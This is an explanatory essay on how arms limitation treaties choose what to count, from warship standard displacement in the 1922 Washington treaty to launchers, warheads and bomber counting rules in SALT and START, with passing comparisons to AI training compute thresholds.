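# Choosing what an arms ceiling counts, from warship tonnage to AI compute

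## What an arms ceiling counts and how to judge a unit

In an arms limitation treaty, states accept a ceiling, or upper limit, on some part of their military strength. Every ceiling needs a unit of account, the quantity used to state the limit and to check that each party has kept to it. Over the past century, negotiators have counted warship tonnage, missile silos, nuclear warheads, soldiers, tanks and the machines that enrich uranium. People who write rules for artificial intelligence (AI) must also choose a unit, and several laws already use the number of calculations that go into training a model as a threshold.

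None of these quantities is what the parties fear. A naval staff wants to know who would win a fleet battle, and nobody can count that in advance. The states that signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in 1990 were worried about the "capability for launching surprise attack and for initiating large-scale offensive action in Europe", as they wrote in its preamble, reproduced in Valka.cz's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces*. Because that capability can't be counted, the preamble goes on to tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, aircraft and helicopters. Each of these is a proxy, something countable that stands in for the strength or danger the treaty is about.

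Nuclear treaties use a proxy too. *Negotiating Primacy*, a history of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) between the United States and the Soviet Union, traces the thinking behind them to *Strategy and Arms Control*, a 1961 book by Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin. If the side that fires first can destroy most of the other's missiles before launch, both governments have a reason to hurry in a crisis. Schelling and Halperin feared this could lead to a war that neither side wanted, and they wanted arms control to weaken the incentive to strike first. Inspectors cannot count that incentive because it is a judgement made by a few leaders, so negotiators focused on the hardware that creates it.

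### The basic vocabulary

A ballistic missile is a rocket that burns for the first few minutes of its flight and then leaves its payload to coast to the target. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is launched from land and has a range above 5,500 kilometres. The drafters of the second Strategic Arms Limitation Talks treaty (SALT II) chose that figure because it is the shortest distance between the north-eastern border of the continental United States and the north-western border of the continental Soviet Union. A launcher is the silo, submarine tube or vehicle from which a crew fires a missile. A warhead is the nuclear explosive that the missile delivers, carried inside a reentry vehicle, a shell that protects it as it falls back through the atmosphere.

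A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads, each able to hit a different target. Throw-weight is the useful weight a missile can send towards its target, including the warheads and the stage that releases them. The superpowers argued over it throughout the START talks. Under START I, a heavy bomber is one that has a range above 8,000 kilometres or is equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model.

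Deployed weapons are those ready for use on a launcher or with a unit, as opposed to those in storage, kept as spares or under repair. A counting rule is a convention that assigns a number to an item, whatever it carries on a given day. The Federation of American Scientists' *Glossary of Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Terms* describes a "warhead" as "a unit of account" for counting toward the limit of 6,000, rather than as a bomb. Under that convention, a heavy bomber armed only with bombs and short-range missiles counted as one warhead, however many weapons were in its bomb bay.

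### Eight treaties and their units

| Treaty | Signed | Unit | Headline ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1922 | Tons of standard displacement (a ship's weight ready for war, without fuel or reserve feed water) | Capital ships, meaning the largest gun-armed warships: 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, 175,000 each for France and Italy |
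| London Naval Treaty | 1930 | Tons, by category of ship | United States, British Commonwealth and Japan in turn: cruisers 323,500, 339,000 and 208,850; destroyers 150,000, 150,000 and 105,500; submarines 52,700 each |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Missile launchers | Silos frozen at 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet; submarine tubes at most 710 and 950 |
| SALT II | 1979 | Missile launchers, heavy bombers and ballistic missiles carried by aircraft | 2,400 for each side, falling to 2,250 from 1981 |
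| CFE | 1990 | Items of equipment | 40,000 tanks, 60,000 armoured combat vehicles, 40,000 artillery pieces, 13,600 combat aircraft, 4,000 attack helicopters, for all parties together |
| START I | 1991 | Deployed missiles and bombers; warheads under counting rules; throw-weight | 1,600, 6,000 and 3,600 metric tons for each side |
| New START | 2010 | Deployed missiles and bombers; warheads | 700 and 1,550 for each side |
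| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | Centrifuges (the spinning machines that enrich uranium) and enriched uranium | 5,060 first-generation centrifuges enriching uranium; a stock of 300 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride |

The totals are less comparable than they look. The Washington capital-ship figures cap the fleet that each power could reach by replacing old ships (full text in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). The British Empire initially kept 580,450 tons of ships, well over its ceiling. Each 1930 cruiser entry adds together two classes, divided by gun calibre, which NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* lists separately.

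In SALT I, the two governments promised not to start building new silos but set no total for them, as FAS's *Interim Agreement* (1972) shows. The SALT I numbers in the table are the silos each already had, as given in the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. The SALT II figures come from the treaty text in The American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*. Neither government ratified SALT II, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American research group, reports that both honoured its terms until 1986.

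The three START I ceilings come from the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *START I Treaty*, and the two New START ceilings come from a copy of that treaty at Aspenia Online (2010). The CFE numbers also appear in a later agreement on adapting the CFE treaty, printed in the Dutch government's gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen (2001).

### Two invented forces

Suppose that Side A has 1,000 missiles, each with one warhead and 4 tons of throw-weight, and Side B has 800 missiles, each with three warheads and 1 ton of throw-weight. Every missile sits in its own silo, which counts as one launcher. A leads in launchers (1,000 to 800) and throw-weight (4,000 tons to 800), while B leads in warheads (2,400 to 1,000), so each side can cite an accurate figure to argue that the other is ahead.

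If the two agree on an equal ceiling, one side has to make all the cuts under each of these three caps. If they cap launchers at 800, A scraps 200 missiles and B scraps none. If they cap warheads at 1,000, B gives up 1,400 and A gives up none. If they cap throw-weight at 800 tons, A keeps 200 of its 1,000 missiles and B loses nothing.

The cuts also change how safe each side is. This example assumes that an attacker needs two warheads to be fairly sure of destroying one silo. Before any treaty, B can aim 2,000 warheads at A's 1,000 silos and keep 400 in reserve, while A can target only 500 of B's 800 silos and has no warheads left. Under the launcher ceiling A has 800 silos, so B needs only 1,600 warheads and keeps 800, which means A has given up 200 silos and is more exposed than before.

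The warhead ceiling does better here. If B keeps all 800 of its missiles but removes some of their warheads, each side can cover 500 of the other's silos, and neither can disarm the other. But B's missile can lift three warheads with 1 ton of throw-weight, so A's, with 4 tons, could lift twelve of the same kind. In total, A's missiles could carry 12,000 warheads and B's 2,400. If the treaty collapsed, or if A cheated, A could pull far ahead without building a new missile. Arms controllers call such a rapid move from permitted holdings to forbidden strength a breakout. A throw-weight ceiling would address that danger, but on the day it took effect it would leave A with 200 warheads against B's 2,400.

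With real forces, too, the side that leads has depended on the unit counted. The Acronym Institute, a British disarmament group, reproduced a State Department fact sheet with the data that the START parties exchanged when Russia was the only former Soviet state that still had counted weapons. The United States led by 1,225 to 981 in deployed missiles and bombers and by 5,966 to 4,732 in warheads, but Russia led by 2,735 metric tons to 1,795 in throw-weight.

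### Six tests for a unit

1. Does the unit track what the parties fear?
2. Can the other side measure it?
3. Can a party gain strength without raising the count?
4. Does it fall evenly on forces of different build?
5. Does it stay meaningful as technology changes?
6. Can anyone measure it before the dangerous thing exists?

Whether a unit measures the right thing depends on what the drafters fear. In the invented case they fear a first strike, so the figure that matters is the number of warheads on one side for each silo on the other. A launcher count gives only the silo half of that ratio. Governments may also want other things from a treaty. The signatories at Washington in 1922 hoped to keep the peace and also to "reduce the burdens of competition in armament", which were financial. A unit can serve one purpose well and another badly. Tonnage, for example, is a reasonable guide to what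 a fleet costs even where it is a poor guide to how the fleet would fight.

This often conflicts with what the parties can measure. The parties to SALT I relied on what diplomats call national technical means, each state's own satellites and other remote sensors, and promised not to interfere with each other's sensors or deliberately hide things from them. Satellites can see silos and submarines, but not the warheads under a missile's nose cone. START I's negotiators therefore agreed on counting rules. A missile of an existing type counted for the number of warheads listed in an agreed database, and one of a new type generally counted for the largest number its owner had flight-tested on it. The other side can watch flight tests, so it can check the number, though the number may be wrong for any particular missile. The negotiators evidently thought this was a good trade-off, and it probably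 was, since a more accurate count that nobody can verify gives the honest party very little protection.

If a party can grow stronger without raising its count, the ceiling shifts the competition to whatever it leaves uncounted. SALT I, for example, capped launchers but did not restrict MIRVs. Drafters usually foresee some of these routes and add rules to block them. The Washington Naval Treaty limited total tonnage, and it also limited any one capital ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches. SALT II barred the parties from enlarging a silo's volume by more than 32 percent when modernizing it, developing ways to reload silos rapidly, or putting more warheads on an existing type of ICBM than they had already tested on it. A long list of such rules suggests that limiting the main unit was not enough by itself.

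Most of the bargaining is over evenness, because states build their forces differently. *Negotiating Primacy* gives American estimates for 1980 that put 75 percent of Soviet strategic warheads on ICBMs and 20 percent on submarines, compared with 24 percent and 50 percent for the United States. Any equal limit on ICBM warheads alone would have restricted the Soviet Union far more than the United States. START I set a sublimit (a lower ceiling inside the larger total) of 154 "heavy" ICBMs, and only the Soviet Union had any, according to the Arms Control Association's *START I at a Glance*.

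Many historians treat START I as a joint effort to make both forces safer. *Negotiating Primacy* argues instead that the Reagan and Bush administrations used the language of stability to direct the cuts at the Soviet weapons they most disliked, and to leave accurate new American ones largely free. The sublimit fits both accounts, because a large missile with many warheads in a fixed silo threatens the other side's silos and is also a tempting target. The sublimit's uneven effect therefore does not by itself prove that it was meant to favor one side.

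New technology can make a unit misleading even if it worked when the parties signed. In the invented example, suppose A's engineers improve their guidance until one warhead is enough for one silo. A's 1,000 warheads now cover all of B's 800 silos, though none of the counted totals has changed. The Washington drafters expected this kind of problem. They classed every aircraft carrier then afloat or under construction as "experimental", so that its owner could replace it at any age, and they arranged for a conference to consider technical developments once the treaty had been in force for eight years. Their definition of a carrier covered only ships above 10,000 tons, and by 1930 the negotiators at London had to rewrite it to include carriers of any size. Planning a review in advance is sensible because the unit will drift, but the states that have gained from the drift will take part in the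 review.

The last test is timing, since a ceiling on something that inspectors can measure only after it is finished may come too late to stop it. Under the Washington rules, each power had to tell the others the planned displacement of a replacement capital ship or carrier and the date builders laid its keel, years before the ship could fight. START I went further with silos, counting each as holding a deployed missile once workers had finished the excavation and concrete, or twelve months after digging began if that came sooner. Submarine tubes counted under SALT II once the boat started sea trials, and under START I as soon as the hull first entered the water. Training compute appeals to lawmakers for the same reason. A developer can estimate it before a training run begins, whereas no one can test what an AI model can do until the model exists.

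## Measuring every navy alike with standard displacement

Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, had already chosen a unit when he opened the Washington conference on 12 November 1921. He told the delegates that his naval experts had advised that the tonnage of capital ships "may fairly be taken to measure the relative strength of navies". He expected each navy's smaller warships to stay in reasonable proportion to its battleships, so one number could represent the whole fleet. The General Board, a panel of officers that advised the US Navy, also considered capital ships the ultimate measure of naval power, according to a lecture published by Kansas State University. It proposed ceilings of 1,000,000 tons each for the American and British battle fleets and 600,000 for the Japanese. Hughes's opening proposal was much lower, at 500,000 tons for the United States, 600,000 for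 Britain and 300,000 for Japan.

Tonnage suits this kind of bargaining because diplomats can add it up across ships and turn it into a ratio that is easy to state publicly. The three main powers soon agreed on 5:5:3. But a tonnage ratio doesn't measure how good the ships are. Hughes's plan let each of the three keep one recently completed battleship, and Japan insisted on keeping a second, the *Mutsu*. Hughes, Arthur Balfour for Britain and Admiral Kato Tomosaburo for Japan met privately to settle the matter. According to the naval history website Navy General Board, they argued about total tonnage and "efficiency", and used the 1916 battle of Jutland to divide old ships from modern ones.

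Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States finished two more battleships, and Britain won the right to build two new ones of 35,000 tons each. This left Britain 56,200 tons ahead of the United States. The negotiators thought that was fair because many of the British ships were older, as the *Taranaki Daily News* of New Zealand reported in *Smaller Navies* (1921). So they were already adjusting for age before they had defined how to measure tonnage.

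The same report shows why they needed a definition. It gave the limit for each new British ship as 35,000 "legend" tons by the British way of measuring and 37,000 tons by the American way. A floating ship's displacement equals its weight, which changes with the oil, water, shells and food aboard. Navies assumed different loads when they quoted a figure. The 2,000-ton gap is nearly 6 percent, which is a lot when the parties have spent weeks haggling over a ratio.

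### Leaving out the fuel

The simplest remedy was to weigh every ship with the same fraction of its fuel, water, ammunition and provisions on board. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), an article on the naval history blog Naval Gazing, explains why the American delegates objected. Their ships had to operate across the Pacific, so they needed far more range than, for example, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean.

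Suppose a 35,000-ton limit includes fuel, and an American battleship needs 6,000 tons of oil and an Italian one 2,000. The American designers then have 29,000 tons for hull, engines, guns and armour, and the Italians have 33,000. If fuel doesn't count, both have 35,000. The American ship is still somewhat weaker, because it needs a larger hull to hold the oil and the hull counts toward the limit, but the disadvantage is much smaller.

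The conference accepted the American argument. The definition of standard displacement in HM Stationery Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924) works like this:

- The ship must be "complete, fully manned, engined, and equipped ready for sea". The weight therefore includes the crew and the machinery, and nobody can measure it until the ship is finished.
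- All armament and ammunition count, and so do equipment, provisions and the crew's fresh water.
- Stores and implements count if the navy intends the ship to carry them in war. What she has on board on a peacetime cruise is irrelevant.
- Fuel does not count, and neither does reserve feed water, the spare water for the boilers.

No ship goes to sea at standard displacement, so a navy has to calculate the figure by weighing the ship in some real state and then adding and subtracting weights.

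The treaty also defined the ton as 2,240 pounds. An American reader might otherwise have assumed 2,000 pounds, and the French and Italians used the metric ton of about 2,205 pounds. France's ten retained battleships totaled 221,170 metric tons, or about 217,700 treaty tons.

Ships already complete were an exception and kept the tonnage ratings their own navies had given them. The totals in the Washington lists of retained ships therefore combine British tons measured one way with American tons measured another. The most likely reason for the exception is that remeasuring the old fleets would have reopened the bargain over which ships to scrap. In Hansard (1929), the record of the British Parliament, Sir Cyril Cobb suggested that the new method would considerably reduce the recorded tonnage of every nation's pre-war ships, and asked whether the Admiralty would apply it to all of them. Lieutenant-Colonel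 Headlam answered that the official Navy List gave standard displacement only for ships completed since the treaty.

Submarines needed a separate definition because they take on water to dive. The London treaty of 1930, in the text at NavWeaps, uses the boat's weight on the surface, leaving out the water inside any part of the structure that isn't watertight. It also excludes fuel, lubricating oil, ballast water and all fresh water, including drinking water, which counts for a surface ship. The treaty then rates each combatant vessel at its weight in the standard condition, without repeating the exception for old ships.

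### A limit on each ship and a limit on each fleet

The treaty used the new unit to cap any one capital ship at 35,000 tons and to cap each navy's replacement fleet. The fleet totals are exact multiples of the ship limit. They allow the United States and the British Empire fifteen ships each of the largest size, Japan nine, and France and Italy five each.

For the three big navies, the tonnage total was close to a count of ships. Their replacement tables list individual battleships of 35,000 tons year by year until 1942. France and Italy reserved the right in writing to divide their tonnage as they liked, and France could have chosen seven ships of 25,000 tons. The fleet total worked differently from a plain count of ships only for these two navies.

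Aircraft carriers had separate total limits of 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan and 60,000 each for France and Italy. A single carrier could weigh up to 27,000 tons, but each power could build two of up to 33,000 tons, including by converting unfinished battleships or battlecruisers that it would otherwise have had to scrap.

Other fighting ships were limited to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns each, with no limit on their total. Britain believed it needed 70 cruisers to police its empire, far more than the United States or Japan wanted, and the dispute became so heated that the conference gave up on limiting the total. In 1930 the negotiators in London set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, with rules on transfers between categories. They exempted all surface warships of up to 600 tons, and those of up to 2,000 tons if they were slow, lightly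 armed and had no torpedoes.

### Designing to the number

Navies quickly began building up to the limit on each ship. The 10,000-ton, 8-inch limit came from an existing British class, the *Hawkins*, and soon became the standard for new cruisers, known as "treaty cruisers". Battleships were also built to the limit. *Professional Notes*, by Rockwell and Heffernan, passed on to American naval officers a report from London that described Britain's two new ships as about 680 feet long and 106 feet wide, with nine 16-inch guns, the largest the treaty allowed. The designers placed all nine guns ahead of the bridge, which shortened the part of the hull that needed the thickest armour. Under a weight limit, designers could use any weight they saved on machinery or structure for guns or protection.

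Navies saved some tonnage by reading the definition closely. Modern battleships had layers of compartments along their sides to absorb torpedo explosions, and some of these layers worked best when full of liquid. In the comments under the Naval Gazing article, its author, "bean", mentions that navies kept this system dry most of the time so that the liquid did not count. Fuel oil was also a convenient filling, since the definition exempted it wherever the ship carried it.

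A reader in the same discussion says that the US Navy relabelled half the ammunition storage in one cruiser class as "emergency reserves". If the navy didn't "intend" to fill that space in war, the shells didn't count toward standard displacement. The same reader claims that designers balanced gun turrets with reserve feed water instead of lead, though bean did not know of a case. Neither commenter cites a document, so these stories are weak evidence that the tricks were common. They do show how the definition could be exploited, through its wording about intention and its exemption of two liquids.

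The best-documented case of stretching the rules involves *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, two unfinished battlecruisers that the US Navy converted into aircraft carriers. The navy could not make them work within the treaty's 33,000-ton limit. The treaty let a power add up to 3,000 tons to an existing ship for protection against aircraft and submarines, and the Americans decided that this clause covered the conversions too. Naval Gazing reports that the navy listed both ships at 33,000 tons, with an asterisk, for nearly their whole careers. Their true standard displacement was 36,000 tons.

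The American reading had some support in the text, but it was the weaker one. The clause covers "retained capital ships or aircraft carriers", and both hulls existed when the powers signed. However, the clause deals with rebuilding ships that a navy already has, and a separate article sets a maximum of 33,000 tons for exactly this kind of conversion. The two ships displaced 72,000 tons but counted as 66,000 against a 135,000-ton allowance.

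### Declared weight and real weight

Other navies reported false figures. The table uses figures common in naval histories, with the real weights rounded because the books differ by a few hundred tons.

| Ship or class | Treaty limit for one ship | Declared | Actual | Excess over declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mogami* class cruisers, Japan | 10,000 tons | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 29% |
| *Zara* class cruisers, Italy | 10,000 tons | 10,000 | about 11,500 | 15% |
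| *Bismarck*, battleship, Germany | 35,000 tons | 35,000 | about 41,700 | 19% |

Germany did not sign the Washington or London treaties, but it accepted the London terms through an agreement with Britain in 1935. Naval Gazing calls Japan's *Mogami* class probably the worst violators of the tonnage limits. By understating the ships' displacement, Japan hid their strength from its rivals and used up less of its cruiser total. Across the four ships, this hid roughly 10,000 tons, enough for another cruiser of the largest permitted size. The ships carried 6-inch guns on turret rings wide enough for 8-inch mounts, so Japan could rearm them later without building new hulls.

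The Washington treaty gave no country the right to inspect another's ships. It did require each country to report the displacement of any new capital ship or carrier, along with the ship's length and beam at the waterline and its mean draft, which is how deep the hull sits in the water. The London treaty extended this requirement to most smaller warships. A rival could calculate whether the reported displacement fit the dimensions, and could check the figures against photographs.

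The British pair were reported to be 680 feet long and 106 feet wide. With an assumed draft of 30 feet, a box of that size would hold about 2.16 million cubic feet. If the hull of such a ship fills 57 percent of the box, it displaces about 1.23 million cubic feet of sea water. Thirty-five cubic feet of sea water weigh one treaty ton, so the ship weighs about 35,200 tons.

An observer can see a ship's length and beam, but the shape of the hull below the waterline is harder to judge. If the hull fills 62 percent of the box formed by its length, beam and draft instead of 57 percent, the ship weighs 38,300 tons with the same declared dimensions. Fuel can also be used to explain extra weight. Each extra foot of draft on a ship this size means roughly 1,400 tons, so 4,000 tons of oil would lower it by almost three feet. An observer who sees the ship riding three feet too deep can't tell whether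 the weight is exempt oil or illegal armour.

On these assumptions a navy could explain away about 20 percent. To go further, it would have to lie about the draft and hope nobody looked closely at the waterline. Bean thinks a navy could hide perhaps 30 percent by reporting false drafts, and that anything beyond that would be increasingly obvious. He gives no source for the figure, and it sounds a little high for a battleship in plain view, but the three cases in the table all fall below it.

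### Tonnage against the six tests

Naval Gazing credits the treaty with stopping an arms race and cutting spending on warships, despite the cheating. Tonnage was a much poorer measure of fighting strength, since a ton of 1912 battleship counted the same as a ton of 1921 battleship. The negotiators knew this, so they spent December 1921 trading old ships for new ones.

Standard displacement was better at limiting a fleet than a single ship, because checking was easier when small differences didn't matter. Anyone could count battleships, and their approximate size was no secret. Japan's battleship ceiling was 60 percent of the American one, so an error of 15 or 20 percent per ship would not have let it overtake the United States. But an error that size could well decide a fight between two cruisers.

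Standard displacement left out much of a navy's strength. Fuel did not count, so giving a ship more range added only the weight of the tanks and the hull around them. The 3,000-ton allowance did not count towards the fleet total either. It was meant for defence against bombs and torpedoes, but thicker decks also helped in a long-range gun battle, which the delegates seem not to have noticed. As fire control improved, ships could hit targets farther away, and navies wanted to raise the guns on their old battleships to a steeper angle. Steeper angles added nothing to the fleet total, but the treaty banned changes to the "general type of mounting". The Americans at first took the ban to cover this work, the British did not, and the Americans later accepted the British reading.

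The choice of what to exclude also determined how much the limit hurt each country. Counting fuel would have hurt the United States most, and excluding it reduced that penalty without removing it. Japan's planners had calculated that they needed 70 percent of American strength to win in the western Pacific, and they accepted 60 percent only with a ban on new bases and fortifications in most of the region. That concession did not concern ships, which suggests that no tonnage rule could have made the deal even by itself. Japan did very well relative to its wealth, since its economy was only 18 percent the size of America's.

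New technology made standard displacement a worse measure of fighting power. Lighter machinery and better structural methods gave ships more fighting power per ton in the 1930s than in 1922, so a constant ceiling allowed a stronger fleet every year. Aircraft were a bigger problem, because the treaty limited total carrier tonnage but not the quality of the planes the carriers flew.

A ship's tonnage can be measured exactly only when the ship is complete, and until then rivals have to rely on a declared figure that may be false. But a battleship takes years to build, so a rival that learns of a new keel has time to lay down its own. Bean found no proper battleship that a country had laid down after entering a war and then finished in time to fight in it.

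## Counting launchers or counting warheads

A rival navy could photograph a battleship and estimate its weight. American and Soviet officials could not see warheads in satellite images, so in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which opened in November 1969, the two governments counted launchers. In May 1972 they signed an Interim Agreement that froze the number of launchers for five years.

The freeze covered launchers in service and under construction, as FAS explains. Each side could add submarine tubes up to a limit, but only by dismantling older launchers. The Arms Control Association gives the figures in the first four rows below.

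| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM silos | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine tubes at signing | 656 | 740 |
| Most submarine tubes allowed | 710 | 950 |
| Most modern missile submarines allowed | 44 | 62 |
| Silos and tubes together at signing | 1,710 | 2,358 |

Trading an old launcher for a new tube did not change the totals in the last row. To reach 710 tubes, for example, the United States had to give up 54 older ICBM launchers, according to Aerospace Corporation (2021). The American delegation wanted to ban missiles on mobile launchers, which are hard to count from above. It did not get a ban, so it formally declared that it would consider any deployment of such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives.

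Washington accepted the smaller total because Moscow was building launchers and it was not. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a transcript of American briefing notes from the month of signing, puts Soviet production at eight or nine submarines a year. At that pace the Soviet navy could have had more than 1,000 submarine missiles within five years, while the next American submarine could not arrive before 1978. The notes mention one exception to American inactivity at sea, the program to put MIRVs on the Poseidon submarine missile, and the freeze did not restrict that program.

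### Warheads under the freeze

The United States had begun deploying MIRVs shortly before the agreement. The Minuteman III, a land-based missile with three warheads, entered service in August 1970, and Poseidon, with up to ten, followed in March 1971. Both went into existing launchers.

Norris and Cochran, researchers at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, reconstructed the results year by year in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*. The table adds together their figures for land-based and submarine missiles and leaves out bombers.

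| End of year | US launchers | US warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1,710 | 1,700 | 1,274 | 1,247 |
| 1972 | 1,710 | 4,028 | 2,050 | 2,005 |
| 1977 | 1,710 | 6,976 | 2,405 | 3,674 |
| 1979 | 1,710 | 7,232 | 2,391 | 6,003 |
| 1985 | 1,668 | 7,870 | 2,378 | 9,292 |

The number of American launchers did not change between 1969 and 1979, while the number of warheads on them more than quadrupled. The number of Soviet launchers rose after 1972 as shipyards finished submarines. The Soviet totals include some old missiles on diesel boats that the 950 limit did not cover. The large Soviet increase in warheads came later. From the end of 1977 to the end of 1979, the Soviet Union added about 2,300 missile warheads while its number of launchers fell slightly.

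These are estimates, and the Soviet ones are probably too high. Norris and Cochran assumed that each Soviet MIRVed missile carried either its maximum number of warheads or the number specified in the treaties, and they thought it unlikely that every missile did. The Pentagon's published estimates, which include bombers, were lower for both countries but also rose between mid-1972 and the start of 1979, from 5,700 to 9,200 for the United States and from 2,500 to 5,000 for the Soviet Union.

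MIRVs were already entering service when the launcher freeze began, so the freeze did not cause this growth. But because it barred new silos, adding warheads became the obvious way to get stronger. If the aim was to make a first strike less attractive, adding warheads was worse than adding silos. The Soviet Union had about 1.5 land-based warheads for each American silo at the end of 1972 and more than six by the end of 1985.

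### Counting by type in SALT II

SALT II's negotiators wanted lower ceilings on MIRVed missiles within the overall launcher total, so they had to decide which launchers held them, and they did this by type. Under the treaty text at The American Presidency Project, a missile type counted as MIRVed if its owner had flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable warheads, even if the owner had also tested it with a single warhead. Every launcher of a type developed and tested for such a missile then counted as a MIRV launcher, except those used only for testing or training.

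This rule deliberately overcounted, to the Soviet Union's disadvantage. All four of its listed MIRVed types had also flown with a single warhead, and Norris and Cochran record single-warhead versions of three of them in service. Those missiles still counted as MIRVed. The Soviet government also agreed to count every ICBM launcher in the Derazhnya and Pervomaysk areas as a MIRV launcher, evidently because nobody could tell from above which silos held which missile. The parties promised that MIRV launchers built later would look different from the outside.

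The type rule sorted launchers without counting warheads. A separate clause limited existing ICBM types to the number of warheads they had been flight-tested with, and the parties wrote down those numbers so they could apply it. The Minuteman III had been tested with seven warheads but had never carried more than three in service. The 550 deployed missiles could have carried 2,200 more warheads at seven each than at three, so the United States promised not to test or deploy the type with more than three.

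Flight tests could also give too low a number. The Trident I submarine missile was listed with seven warheads because that was the most it had released in a test. Norris and Cochran point out that counting simulated releases would have made the figure eight, the number the navy designed the missile to carry and planned to deploy on it. The parties fixed this problem for tests after 1 May 1979 by counting each release maneuver, whether or not a warhead came off.

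### Attributing warheads to missiles in START I

By the time of START I, the parties wanted to limit warheads directly. On 9 December 1987, during Mikhail Gorbachev's visit to Ronald Reagan in Washington, they argued about how to do it, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Admiral Howe proposed that the treaty list a number of warheads for each existing missile type and that inspectors check it. A Soviet inspector could pick, for example, tube number 8 on an American submarine, and the Americans would take out the missile and let him count its warheads.

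Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who led the Soviet team, wanted flight tests to set the number. He worried that a side could test a missile with 12 or 14 warheads, declare 10, and quickly add the rest if relations worsened. Howe answered that the United States did not want to give up testing missiles with more warheads than it deployed on them, because it might need to modernize. Ronald Lehman, another American negotiator, suggested that flight tests might set the number for new missile types, while the two sides agreed on a number for existing types.

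START I was close to Lehman's suggestion, with warhead numbers taken from a database for existing missile types and from flight tests for new ones. The State Department's text, *START Treaty*, also sets a minimum for most new types, so that an owner could not test a big missile with one or two warheads and claim a low count. The minimum is 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on it, rounded down. For a missile with 1,100 kilograms of throw-weight and a 100-kilogram reentry vehicle, that is 440 divided by 100, or 4.4, so the missile counts as carrying at least four warheads.

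FAS's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a copy of the American government's commentary, explains the 40 percent figure. Modern missiles use roughly half their throw-weight for reentry vehicles, but Soviet negotiators insisted on the lower number because some of their designs were less efficient.

The treaty let each side lower the warhead counts of some existing missile types, with precautions against the danger Akhromeyev had raised. A party that took more than two warheads off a missile type generally had to destroy the platforms that had held them and fit smaller ones. The SS-N-18, a Soviet submarine missile, was a special case. The parties had agreed in 1987 to count it at seven warheads, but in late 1990 the Soviet government stated that it had reduced every one to three and destroyed the seven-warhead platforms. The treaty's database therefore listed it at three, and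 the four warheads removed from each missile counted toward the limit on reductions the Soviet Union could claim.

### The dispute over bombers

Observers can learn much less about a bomber from testing. Lehman argued on 9 December that crews could load an aircraft with different mixes of weapons, electronic equipment and fuel, so nobody could establish what a particular bomber carried on a particular day. He said a count based on what it could carry in theory would be unrealistic and cause constant quarrels. The American side therefore proposed counting every heavy bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles as carrying six, while allowing it to carry up to 20.

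Viktor Karpov, a Soviet negotiator, asked whether a bomber carrying 12 weapons could count as six. Paul Nitze, who led the American team, had already said that the attributed number was for counting purposes and that individual aircraft could carry more. He said the B-1 could carry six and the B-52 up to 20.

Akhromeyev wanted observed flight tests to set the number for each bomber type because of geography. Soviet bombers flew only from Soviet territory, and on a mission to the United States and back they would need so much fuel that the older ones might carry six cruise missiles and the new ones only slightly more. American bombers could also use bases in Spain and Guam, closer to their targets, and could carry more missiles in place of fuel. By his figures, counting six missiles for every bomber would have been about right for Soviet bombers and far too low for many American ones. He also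 felt that Moscow had already conceded enough on bombers by accepting a lenient count for those carrying bombs and short-range missiles.

The group did not settle the matter that day. The final rule in START I attributes ten warheads to each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, and eight to each of the first 180 Soviet ones. Each additional bomber counts as one warhead for every such missile in the largest load its type and variant is equipped to carry. An American bomber may carry at most 20 of these missiles and a Soviet one at most 16.

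The Americans got the principle of an attributed number accepted. The Soviets got a number higher than six and the rule for additional bombers, which the American commentary describes as a compromise to ease Soviet concern about undercounting. If every aircraft were fully loaded, 150 American bombers could carry 1,500 uncounted cruise missiles and 180 Soviet bombers could carry 1,440. These totals are so close that the negotiators probably meant to balance them.

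### One hundred bombers under different rules

New START, signed in 2010, dropped attribution for missiles. Under the treaty text at NTI, the parties counted the reentry vehicles actually on each deployed missile, and inspectors could check a declared number much as Howe had proposed in 1987. But the parties counted each deployed bomber as one warhead.

Suppose that the United States has 100 bombers with 20 long-range nuclear cruise missiles on each.

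| Rule | Warheads per bomber | Counted total | Uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual load | 20 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Soviet proposal of 1987, after a test with 20 | 20 | 2,000 | 0 |
| American proposal of 1987 | 6 | 600 | 1,400 |
| START I | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| New START | 1 | 100 | 1,900 |

If the force grows to 200 bombers, its real load doubles to 4,000 warheads. START I counts 1,500 for the first 150 bombers and 1,000 for the other 50, for a total of 2,500. New START counts 200. Under START I, the number of uncounted warheads stops growing after the 150th bomber, but under New START every extra bomber adds another 19, until the force reaches the separate limit on missiles and bombers.

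### What the discount buys and hides

With an attributed number, each side can check the other's bombers by counting the aircraft and looking at how they are equipped, rather than by inspecting bomb bays when they happen to be loaded. By 2010 neither country kept nuclear weapons aboard its bombers in peacetime, so a count of actual loads would have been zero.

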